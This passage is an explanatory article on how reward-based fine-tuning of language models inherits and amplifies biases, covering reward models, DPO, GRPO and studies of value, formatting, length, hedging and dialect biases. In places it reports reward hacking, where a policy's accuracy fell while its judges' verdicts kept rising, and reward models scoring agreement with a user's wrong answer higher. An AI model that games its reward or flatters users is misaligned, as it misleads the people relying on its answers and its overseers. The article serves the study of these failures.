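# How reinforcement-learning fine-tuning inherits and amplifies bias from earlier training

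## How a model is fine-tuned with rewards, and where bias can enter

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text before it. Developers build chat assistants and coding agents from such models in two broad phases. Pretraining on an enormous body of text gives the model most of its knowledge. Post-training, a series of smaller training stages, then teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions. Several of the later stages use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, a scoring system rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. When the scores come from a learned model of people's preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

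Each stage of training starts from the model that the previous stage produced. A tendency the model picks up early, such as a political leaning from the pretraining text, can therefore remain in the finished model, and the rewards can strengthen it.

### From pretraining to a model that answers

A freshly pretrained model continues text, so it may not answer a question. For example, it may follow the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with similar questions about Germany and then Italy (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

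In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to imitate the responses. They use the same next-token loss as in pretraining but count only the response tokens. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for later recipes, used roughly 10,000 examples at this stage, most written by people. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI in 2024, used about a million, most written by other language models. The base model of any fine-tuning stage is the model that stage starts from, and a pretrained model is one that has had no fine-tuning.

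### Preference pairs and the reward model

A model learns from imitation what a response looks like, but not which of two passable responses is better. People also find it much easier to compare two answers than to write a good one. Developers therefore sample two responses to the same prompt and ask a person, or another language model, to pick one. The judge may be able to grade the preference from "slightly better" to "much better", but training commonly uses only which response was chosen and which was rejected. Both responses may contain errors, since the judge is only asked which one is preferable.

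A reward model turns these comparisons into a score for any response. Developers usually take the SFT model, add a small linear layer that converts its final internal state into a single number, and train the whole on the pairs. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which treats the probability of a choice as a function of the difference between two scores:

P(y_c preferred to y_r | x) = σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

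Here x is the prompt, y_c the chosen response, y_r the rejected one and r the reward model's score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of one point gives 73%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the choices the judges made:

L = −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

The loss on a pair is about 0.31 when the reward model scores the preferred response one point above the other, and about 1.31 when it scores that response one point below, so the pairs it misorders influence training most.

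Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference-learning methods, point out that the model makes two strong assumptions, that preferences depend only on score differences and that they are transitive (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should tend to prefer A to C). They note that real preferences violate both. Judges also disagree with one another, and a single score per response cannot record that disagreement.

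Even perfect data would not fully determine the scores. Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves the differences between them unchanged, and so the predicted choices too. More troublingly, many different reward functions can fit the same comparisons, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Bias Substitution*. If the better answers in a dataset also happen to be longer, it may be impossible to tell from the labels alone whether the judges were rewarding quality or length.

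### The objective and its optimum

Reinforcement learning now optimises the policy, meaning the language model under fine-tuning, viewed as a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y to a prompt x. Maximising the reward alone would be risky, because the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want and is reliable only on text like the text it saw in training. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a fixed copy of the starting model, the reference model π_ref:

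maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

The average is over prompts and the policy's own responses. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over those responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses, and it grows quickly when the policy favours responses that the reference model would almost never give. A larger weight β keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

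This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take over from earlier work and build on:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

The optimal policy π* gives each response its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If Z(x) is the rescaling constant, writing the objective in terms of π* gives, for each prompt x, β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

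To see how the two factors interact, suppose that 10% of the reference model's responses open by complimenting the user, and that the reward model scores those responses 0.135 points higher than otherwise equal ones. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap means judges pick the complimentary version 53.4% of the time. With β = 0.1, the reward factor is exp(1.35), or about 3.9, and the share of complimentary openings at the optimum is 30%. The share is 11% with β = 1 and 62% with β = 0.05. If the reward gap were zero, the share would stay at 10% for any β.

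The example also shows why the size of the scores matters as well as their order. Lamparth and colleagues note that multiplying all rewards by a constant c has the same effect as dividing β by c. Two reward models that rank every pair of responses in the same order can therefore lead to different policies.

In the standard pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the SFT model generates the response pairs for labelling, often supplies the reward model's initial weights, serves as the reference model, and is the starting point for the policy. A skew in the SFT model can therefore affect the final policy through each of these four roles.

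### PPO, GRPO, DPO and best-of-N

The formula for π* describes the best policy for the objective. Actual training only approaches it, and the methods differ in how.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) both learn from rollouts, the responses that the policy generates during training. For each rollout, the algorithm computes an advantage, which measures how much better the response did than expected. It then makes the tokens in the response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

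PPO gets its expectation from a second network, the value model, which predicts the eventual reward at each token. PPO also limits the size of each update by comparing a token's current probability with its probability when the policy generated the rollout. Once the ratio of the two has moved past a set margin in the favoured direction, that token contributes nothing more to the update.

GRPO keeps the limit and drops the value model. It samples a group of responses to one prompt and compares them with each other:

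A_i = ( r_i − group mean ) / group standard deviation

If one response in a group of four earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successful response gets an advantage of +1.73, and each of the others gets −0.58. A group in which every response earns the same reward yields no reward signal.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither rollouts nor a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the optimum backwards, to express the reward through the policy: r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x). Inside the Bradley-Terry formula the Z(x) terms cancel, since both responses share a prompt. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

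L = −log σ( β · log[ π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x) ] − β · log[ π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x) ] )

Minimising the DPO loss widens the gap in log-probability between chosen and rejected responses, relative to the reference model, with the most weight on pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. DPO drops the separate reward model but still depends on the labels and the reference model, so the policy still learns what the reward model would have learned. Raheja and Pochhi add that DPO's KL constraint holds only at the solution and does not restrain the policy during training, which they connect to DPO's tendency to overfit.

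Best-of-N samples N responses to a prompt, scores them with the reward model and returns the top one, without training the policy. A related method, rejection sampling, also fine-tunes the model on the top-scoring responses.

### Checkable rewards

Some tasks allow a simpler reward. If a model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20, a short program can extract the final answer and award 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs unit tests. Researchers call this training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and it is the main method for training models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

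A learned reward estimates what a judge would like, while a checkable reward tests one property of a response and ignores everything else. Using a checkable reward removes the human labellers and the pretrained scoring network, along with any biases they carry. But two responses that reach 77, one in plain arithmetic and the other through a snippet of Python, earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour either format.

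Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models also drop the KL penalty, because a checker is harder to exploit than a reward model and they want the policy to explore further. This sets β to zero, where the formula for π* no longer applies directly. Raheja and Pochhi explain that maximising reward without the penalty puts all probability on the single highest-scoring response. When the reward is either 1 or 0, however, many responses tie for the highest score. The objective is equally satisfied by any of them, so the starting model and the mechanics of the update determine which ones the trained model favours.

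### Bias, and what it means to inherit, amplify or persist

Bias, or skew, is a systematic tendency in a model's outputs or scores that the training goal did not call for. It includes social and political leanings, as well as habits of writing long answers, agreeing with the user or reasoning in a particular format. Lamparth and colleagues formally define a feature of a response as spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and the other measured features are fixed. This test is conservative because a feature can be relevant and still be overvalued. Longer answers sometimes contain more of what the user needed, so length may count as relevant even when a reward model gives it far too much weight.

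A model inherits a bias when it starts a training stage with a bias from an earlier one. If 10% of an SFT model's responses open with a compliment, a policy that begins as a copy of it has the same rate before the first update. Training amplifies the bias if the rate then rises, say to 30%. The bias persists if it remains after further training, for example if the rate is still 28% after another stage on new data. Descriptions of these changes need to state a baseline, because the comparison depends on it. If a later stage instead lowers the rate from 30% to 15%, the bias is smaller than it was after the previous stage but still 50% more common than in the SFT model.

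### Where bias can enter

The pipeline offers six places for a bias to get in or to grow.

- The language model under the reward model. Only the small scoring layer is new. The rest of the network arrives with whatever associations pretraining and SFT left in it, before it has seen a single preference label.
- The labels. Human judges may favour length, confident wording or agreement with their own views, and AI judges have tastes of their own. The way developers build the pairs matters as well. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models of 2025, Lambert describes preference data in which a large Qwen model wrote the chosen responses and a very small one the rejected responses. Any consistent difference in style between those two models then looks like a difference in quality.
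- The reference model. Its probabilities multiply the reward factor in π*, so its habits carry over wherever the reward is indifferent to them.
- The policy's own samples. PPO and GRPO can reward only what the policy generates. A kind of response that never turns up in the rollouts earns nothing, however good it would have been, and this holds with or without a KL penalty.
- The update rule. Limits on step size, averaging over response length and division by the group's standard deviation all change how much each response counts. Lambert notes that the last of these gives extra weight to questions that the policy gets almost always right or almost always wrong.
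- Outputs reused in later training. For its reasoning model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek took a checkpoint from the middle of its reinforcement learning, used it to generate and filter a dataset of about 800,000 examples, and fine-tuned on the result. Several 2026 recipes train a set of specialist models and then teach a single final model to match them: nine specialists for Kimi K3, more than ten for DeepSeek V4. A habit that one round of rewards has strengthened can in this way become the next round's starting point.

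## What a reward model inherits from the language model it is built on

A reward model is a language model with a new scoring layer, so preference training starts from billions of weights that pretraining and instruction tuning have already shaped. Many reward functions fit the same preference labels, which leaves the starting weights a large influence on which one the model learns. For example, a dataset of everyday chat requests may not contain a single pair that compares independence with friendship. The training loss then hardly depends on which of the two the reward model scores higher, and the scores will mostly follow associations the network learned before preference training.

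### Scoring every one-word answer

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to look for such leanings, called exhaustive token search. The researchers paired a prompt that calls for a very short answer, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", with each token in the reward model's vocabulary. The reward model scored every pair, and sorting the scores ranked every one-token response. That takes about 256,000 scores for a reward model based on Google's Gemma 2 and about 128,000 for one based on Meta's Llama 3. Because the search covers every token, the result doesn't depend on which answers a researcher thought to test.

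The search covered ten open reward models from RewardBench, a public leaderboard. One developer had trained two of them on the same preference data, one based on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "love", followed closely by "wonder" and "hope". The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest, at 3.36, and "LOVE" slightly lower, at 3.25.

Across the whole vocabulary, the influence of the base model looks modest. The choice of base model alone explained about 27% of the variance in how similar the ten rankings were to each other. Once the regression also included each model's leaderboard position, the coefficient for the base model was only 0.05, against 0.69 for leaderboard position. Ten models are too few to separate the two factors well, since the three large Gemma-based models also held the three best positions. Most of the vocabulary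 is word fragments, code and foreign scripts, so there could still be a clear difference on value-laden words even though the average effect is small.

### Agency and communion in ten reward models

Much the same team then tested such words directly in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), using a validated word list from psychology. Psychologists often describe human motives along two dimensions, agency and communion. Agency concerns the pursuit of individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion concerns relationships with others ("love", "family", "friendship"). The list contains many stems, such as "achiev*", which the team expanded by hand into 963 full words, 162 of them nouns.

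Ten leading reward models, six based on Llama 3 and four on Gemma 2, then scored words from the list as answers to 54 prompts. Half of the prompts asked for the best thing, combining three adjectives ("greatest", "best", "most good"), three scopes ("ever", "of all time", "in the world") and three ways of asking for a single word. The other half asked for the worst thing in the same 27 ways. For each reward model and prompt, the team calculated the median rank of the agency words and of the communion words.

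On the positive prompts, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. On the negative prompts, both differences reversed. The reversal is the most convincing part of the result, because a reward model that gave certain words high scores regardless of the prompt would have ranked them high on both sets of prompts. The effect was moderate, with a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, meaning that the two families' averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart and their distributions overlapped heavily.

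The top of the ranking matters most for training because optimisation pushes a policy towards the highest-scoring responses. On average, five of the ten highest-scoring tokens for the Gemma-based reward models were communion words, such as "love", and none were agency words, such as "freedom". For the Llama-based models, the averages were 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

The results were less consistent for a second word list, which covered five moral foundations. On positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words for care, loyalty and sanctity lower. Only the difference for care reversed on the negative prompts. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, which suggests that the rankings reflect the words themselves as much as the values they name.

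Reward models normally score paragraphs, so one-word answers give only a limited view of their behaviour. The 2025 paper also used an optimisation method from research on jailbreaks to find high-scoring responses of several tokens, and these showed the same qualitative patterns, which Christian and colleagues call preliminary evidence. They did not train policies against the ten reward models, so the effect on a finished chatbot is inferred from the scores. Model size also complicates the comparison, because three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters and no Llama-based one has more than 8 billion.

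### The same leaning in the language models underneath

If the reward models got this difference from their base models, the base models should already show it. The team measured the probabilities that two small models of similar size, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, assigned to 82 nouns from the list as answers to the 54 prompts. On positive prompts, Llama ranked agency nouns higher and Gemma ranked communion nouns higher. The pattern reversed on negative prompts. This held for both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained versions.

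A second test treats the difference between two language models as if it were a reward. It reuses the rearrangement behind DPO, which expresses the reward through the optimal policy and the reference model. Take any two language models, π₁ and π₂, and put π₁ in the place of the reference model and π₂ in the place of the optimum. The reward that would turn π₁ into π₂ is then

r(x, y) = β · log( π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

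The last term does not affect how responses to the same prompt rank. The remaining term, β · log(π₂/π₁), is the implicit reward between the two models. It describes how the models differ, even if neither was trained from the other, and it allows an exhaustive token search without any reward model.

In its raw form the measure has a practical flaw. Suppose one model gives a junk token a probability of one in a trillion and the other gives it one in a hundred million. Neither will ever produce the token, yet the log-ratio is 9.2. A word that rises from 10% to 50%, which any user would notice, gets only 1.6. The team therefore multiplied each log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. With p for the probability under π₁ and q for the probability under π₂, the score is

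½ (p + q) · (log q − log p)

The junk token now scores almost exactly zero and the common word 0.48. To check the measure, the team fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". When they compared this copy with the original, using the same prompt format as in training, those ten words had the ten highest weighted scores.

The weighted score for the change from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B ranked "Freedom" first among 85,517 shared tokens and "Love" second to last, ahead only of a Markdown formatting mark. The team then compared every pairing of instruction-tuned models from the two families, with Gemma 2 models from 2 to 27 billion parameters and Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap generally grew with model size. Size is therefore unlikely to explain the earlier result,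 although all 21 comparisons use the same prompt and the same two words.

The probabilities show that the leaning existed before any preference training, but not how it passes from a model's predictions into a new scoring layer. Christian and colleagues leave that question to interpretability research. Not every leaning of a reward model comes from pretraining. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) found that instruction tuning the backbone reversed the reward model's average dialect preference.

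### Training on identical preferences

Public reward models differ in many ways besides their base model. To isolate the base model's influence, the team trained its own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B Instruct, using the same preference pairs and settings for both. They used about 77,000 pairs from one dataset, Skywork, and subsets of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from another, Unified Feedback. They saved each reward model every 1,000 steps and ran the token search on every saved copy.

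On the Skywork data, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start. It narrowed over the first four saved copies and stabilised about a third of the way through training, but never closed. The largest changes in word scores brought the models closer together. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words like "choice" and lowered them for communion words like "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for "marriages" and "families" and lowered its score for "accuracy". At 16 pairs per step, the models had not yet seen all 77,000 pairs when the gap stopped narrowing, so a lack of new examples cannot explain why it stopped.

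Runs with more pairs ended with a smaller gap, and the team estimates that mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma takes roughly 100,000 pairs. That estimate comes from a handful of runs on models of 2 and 3 billion parameters. The runs also used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. Adjusting every weight might remove more of the base model's influence with the same data. But the implicit-reward gap grows with model size, so larger base models could need more pairs.

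The estimate did not hold for a third model family. When the team repeated the training with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, the reward model leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based one. The gap between it and the other two models did not shrink during training on Skywork and, if anything, grew. The gap with both models remained after training on 106,000 Unified Feedback pairs.

Another group trained a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model on an even larger dataset, about 632,000 pairs followed by the Skywork data, and the two still differed clearly on agency and communion. However, the group's method keeps the layer that predicts the next token and adds a penalty that preserves the model's ability to generate text, which may protect associations that preference training would otherwise weaken. The "love" and "freedom" pair from 2025 came from the same method, so it may overstate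 what remains after ordinary preference training.

Preference data can also quickly reverse a preference inherited from the language model when the labels address it directly. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B Instruct assigned the harmful response a higher likelihood in 25% of 799 test pairs. A reward model built from it scored the harmful response higher in 88% of them after training on just 1,000 medical pairs whose labels favoured harmful answers. Likelihoods and rewards are different measures, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large change. Inheritance is probably strongest on questions that the labels barely address, such as those about broad values like agency and communion.

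These experiments measure how far reward models differ from one another. They have no neutral baseline, and nobody knows where an unbiased model would rank "freedom". The controlled runs still show bias, in the sense of a tendency that the training goal did not require, because if the same labels lead to different rankings, at least one ranking reflects something other than the labels.

### Higher scores for familiar text

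A reward model may also inherit a bias toward text like its base model's. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) collected eight language models' responses to 977 prompts and had reward models from several lineages rank them. Some of the eight surely wrote better answers than others, so the researchers compared how different reward models ranked the same responses. Reward models based on Llama, Qwen and Tülu each ranked text from their own lineage slightly higher than the other reward models did.

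The training data only partly explains this. Reward models trained on the Tülu preference set, which includes responses from a Tülu model, favoured Tülu's text more strongly. But the effect of the base model remained when the team looked at each preference set separately. A reward model also inherits abilities from its base model. With the same preference data, a reward model based on pretrained Llama 8B averaged 64.9 on the team's benchmark, and one based on the instruction-tuned version averaged 72.8.

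Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured sensitivity to style more continuously. For each of 4,800 responses, they calculated how probable the text was under each of ten language models, then subtracted the median for the other models. A high result means the response is typical of that model in particular, not just ordinary text. The correlations between this number and the scores of five reward models were weak, averaging about 0.1 in absolute size, but every reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4. Some styles earned higher rewards and others lower ones. Since model-written text is common in preference data, these correlations could come from the labelled examples as well as from the base model.

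Fein and colleagues point out that a policy may earn inflated rewards when its reward model favours the style of the base model the two share. They also cite Malik and colleagues' finding that RLHF works better when the reward model and the policy have the same base. This gives developers a reason to use a shared base despite the risk of inflated rewards, though some of the advantage could itself come from rewarding familiar style.

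Evidence from language models that act as judges, without a scoring layer, is mixed. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reviews studies in which judges favoured models from their own family by 3 to 12 points, but finds no detectable advantage for a judge's own model in the data it analyses. It also cites work in which judges gave higher scores to more predictable text, regardless of who wrote it. If reward models behave the same way, part of their preference for a lineage would be a preference for predictable wording.

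In the 2025 token search, all ten reward models gave higher scores to more common English words when the prompt asked for the best thing ever, and seven did so when it asked for the worst. Positive words are more common in English, which might explain the first result. After the researchers controlled for sentiment, the effect appeared in two reward models for "best" and eight for "worst". A word's frequency has little bearing on whether it names the worst thing in the world, but it strongly affects a language model's predictions. The researchers suggest that some of this influence carries over from the pretrained model into the rewards.

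### Errors that several reward models share

Developers sometimes average several reward models (an ensemble) in the hope that their errors cancel. A common origin limits how well this works. In an early experiment, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determined their initial weights and their sample of the pretraining text. The paper then built five reward models from each copy, again varying the seed, for a total of 25 per task and size.

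On held-out comparisons like those in the training data, the 25 reward models performed almost equally well. For summaries, the largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But they diverged when used to select responses. If one reward model picked the best of N samples, others from the same pretrained copy also scored the pick highly, while those from different copies scored it significantly lower. Given 16 responses, two reward models from different copies disagreed on the best one more than half the time. Changing only the random seed in pretraining gave the reward models different blind spots, which training on the preference data did not remove.

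An ensemble should therefore gain more from reward models that were pretrained separately, and it did. On the summarisation task, the largest single reward models selected summaries that beat the SFT model's output 85.3% of the time on average. Averaging five reward models built on the same pretrained model raised the rate to 87.3%, and averaging five that were pretrained separately raised it to 90%.

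Some errors survived both kinds of averaging. In the data on helpful dialogue, about 8% of both chosen and rejected responses contained a list. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble of five separately pretrained reward models, about half of the policy's responses contained one. All five models had learned to score lists too highly, so averaging their scores did not remove the error. The models still shared the same architecture, source of pretraining text and preference labels.

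Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a general version of this. Suppose that each reward model's score is the true reward, plus an error b(x, y) that all of them share, plus an independent error of its own. As the number of reward models grows, the independent errors average out, and the true reward that the optimal policy earns approaches that of

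π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( [ r_true(x, y) + b(x, y) ] / β )

Averaging n reward models shrinks the errors that differ between them in proportion to 1/√n, but it does not reduce the error they share. If a hundred reward models all score a complimentary opening 0.135 points too high, so does their average. With β = 0.1, such openings rise from 10% of responses to 30%, as they would with one reward model.

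Combining judges from different model families does not guarantee that their errors are independent. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy learned mathematics from the averaged verdicts of four language models, one each from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Its accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the verdicts kept getting more favorable. One of the four judges was the policy itself, which may have made the average easier to exploit, and all four were prompted language models without a trained scoring layer. Checking where the judges disagreed would not have been a reliable safeguard. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that disagreement can reveal only errors specific to individual judges, not errors they all share.

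## Biases that preference data puts into reward models

Reward models built on unrelated base models can make the same mistake if they were trained on the same labels. A preference label records which response won but not why. Suppose a judge picks a response because it is accurate, and the response also uses bold text. The training loss falls if the reward model raises its score for accuracy, for bold text or for both. Any feature that appears more often in winning responses than in losing ones can therefore be rewarded.

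The Bradley-Terry model gives a rough estimate of how much a formatting preference in the data can raise a reward model's scores. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, counted formatting habits in several preference datasets. In one, GPT-4 compared responses from 258 language models with its own. Bold text appeared in 42.8% of the preferred responses and 16.8% of the rejected ones. If the two responses in a pair use bold text independently of each other, the bold one wins about 79% of the pairs in which only one has it. A reward model with no other information would fit those results by adding 1.3 points for bold text. In about 50,000 votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, the shares were 7.6% and 4.5%, which imply a win rate of 63% and a bonus of 0.55 points.

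Judges may like bold text, perhaps because it makes an answer easier to skim. That would be a real preference, even if the developer would rather not reward it so heavily. Alternatively, stronger models may use more bold text and judges may choose their answers for the content, which would make the correlation between bold text and judges' choices accidental. In that case, a policy that learns to add bold text isn't giving judges something they want. Researchers can distinguish these explanations with matched responses, which are versions of the same answer that differ only in the feature under test, but not by counting how often judges choose answers with bold text.

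### Lists, bold text and links

Zhang and colleagues took responses that contained a formatting pattern and removed it, making 200 matched pairs per pattern. An indifferent judge would choose the formatted version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose it in 89.5% of pairs for bold text, 87% for links and 76% for lists. This shows that GPT-4 Turbo favors the formatting itself, and a reward model can learn that preference by fitting its labels accurately. The data on human votes are only counts, which can't show whether Arena users like lists or like the models that write them.

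One reward model, FsfairX, allows a direct comparison of labels and scores, because its 700,000 training pairs are public.

| Feature | Share of winners in the training data | Share of losers | How often the version with the feature scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 2.40% | 1.74% | 95.5% |
| List | 14.99% | 10.77% | 68.5% |
| Link | 2.15% | 1.89% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative tone | 5.58% | 5.19% | 59.5% |
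| Exclamation mark | 15.41% | 15.93% | 28.5% |
| Emoji | 0.49% | 0.61% | 15.0% |

FsfairX gave higher scores to the four features that were more common in winners and lower scores to the two that were more common in losers. The differences in the data were small, less than one percentage point for bold text. The last column shows only how often the formatted version scored higher, so even a tiny but consistent bonus could produce 95.5%.

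Reward scores do not always match the data this closely. Zephyr, a model trained with DPO, learned from a dataset in which 34.5% of preferred responses and 27.9% of rejected ones contained lists, but its implicit reward was higher for the version with a list exactly half the time. The reward was higher for the version with exclamation marks in 72% of pairs, although exclamation marks were slightly rarer in the preferred responses.

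Zhang and colleagues provided stronger evidence that the data can cause the bias by training their own reward models, all from the same Llama 3 model. The reward model trained on ordinary preference data favoured bold text in 89% of matched pairs and lists in 92.5%. When they deleted every pair containing either format before training, the rates fell to 57.5% and 51%. They then added matched pairs, always labelling the formatted version as the winner. Adding bold pairs equal to 0.7% of the dataset, at most about 500 examples, brought the rate for bold text back up to 88%. The same share of list pairs raised the rate for lists to 77.5%.

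So few examples were enough partly because the rest of the filtered data contained no information about formatting preferences. The added pairs were also identical apart from the format, so only the format could account for the labels. Ordinary datasets contain some pairs that favor a given format and some that disfavor it, so a few hundred biased labels would probably have less effect.

### Length in newer reward models

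Developers have known about length bias for years, and some now select their training data to avoid it. To see how well this works, Fein and colleagues tested four strong recent reward models and an older one, which the OpenAssistant project built on the language model DeBERTa and released in 2023. Three of the recent models come from the same Skywork training pipeline but use different base models, and the fourth comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2).

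For each of a set of grade-school maths problems, the researchers collected a wrong answer of about 184 words and a correct one of about 171. They then had a language model expand the correct answer to about 477 words. If length had no influence, a reward model would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer was short or long. The table shows how often it preferred each version of the correct answer, along with the result of a separate test of hedging.

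| Reward model | Short correct answer beats wrong one | Long correct answer beats wrong one | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points |
| Ai2, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points |

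The older reward model could not tell correct answers from wrong ones of similar length, yet it chose the long correct answer 84% of the time because it was rewarding length. The four newer models penalized length, and their accuracy fell by between 7.5 and 25 points when the correct answer was long. They often preferred a wrong answer to a correct one padded to almost three times its length, which goes beyond the dislike of padding that a judge might reasonably have. Fein and colleagues attribute this to over-correction in the training data.

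On the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, all five reward models tended to score longer responses higher, so the newer ones do not appear to favour short answers in general. The rank correlations were 0.27 to 0.47 for the newer models and 0.61 for the older one. These figures mix responses to different prompts, and some prompts may call for answers that are both longer and better. When the team collected 64 responses to each of several hundred everyday prompts, the average size of the correlation was 0.32 with all prompts pooled but only 0.10 among responses to the same prompt.

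The same-prompt figure matters more for training, because best-of-N and GRPO both compare responses to the same prompt. For the four newer reward models, it ranged from −0.06 to 0.13 on everyday prompts and was almost zero on maths problems. The penalty for length is therefore clear when someone deliberately pads an answer, but barely detectable among a model's ordinary samples.

### Hedging, answer position and model style

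To test how reward models treat expressed uncertainty, Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. They argue that a good reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. But hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points over four sets of questions. The newer reward models also preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones, and on maths questions they scored the hedged wrong answer higher in less than 6% of cases.

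This bias may well begin as a real preference. A judge who knows the right answer has good reason to prefer it without a disclaimer, so the preferred answers in the training data will tend to sound confident. This becomes a problem when a reward model applies the same preference to answers it cannot judge. On the maths questions, the newer reward models preferred the unhedged wording of the correct answer more than 99% of the time, including on questions where they had scored a wrong answer above the right one. The size of the bias varies with the material. On one set of general-knowledge questions, the Ai2 reward model preferred the hedged wrong answer in 63% of cases.

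Position bias is harder to explain as anyone's preference. The team listed several possible answers in the question and moved the correct one around. In multiple-choice format, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions was 15 to 28 points for the older reward model, depending on the dataset, and 1 to 17 points for the newer ones. When the options appeared in a sentence, the older reward model did better if the correct one came last, and the newer ones generally did better if it came first.

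Preference datasets rarely contain multiple-choice questions, so the labels may not be the source of this bias. The Skywork results also suggest that the base model has some influence. On maths questions with the options written in a sentence, the gap between first and last position was 24 points for the Llama-based reward model, but 7.5 and 4.4 points for the two based on Qwen.

The evidence on model style is weaker because it comes from correlations rather than matched responses. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5 7B, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37, although three of the five aren't built on a Qwen model. A pattern shared across different base models could come from the preference data, or it could reflect quality, since Qwen2.5 7B is one of the more capable of the ten models compared. But quality is unlikely to explain everything, because correlations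 were close to zero for text typical of Gemma 3 12B, a newer and larger model.

The older OpenAssistant reward model also gave higher scores to text typical of Llama 2 7B, while all three newer Skywork models gave it lower scores. In a separate test, Fein and colleagues used questions that the reward model otherwise got right. When a user suggested a wrong answer, agreeing with the user scored higher in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the reward model.

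### Two studies of dialect

Dialect is tied to who the writer is, unlike length and formatting, which any writer can choose. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They took 1,843 prompts from the first version of RewardBench, each with a better and a worse response, and used fixed rules to translate the prompts and responses from mainstream American English into AAL. Ten rules changed the grammar and ten changed the spelling to reflect pronunciation. In earlier tests of the spelling rules, linguistics students who spoke AAL rated the results 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning and 3.01 for naturalness.

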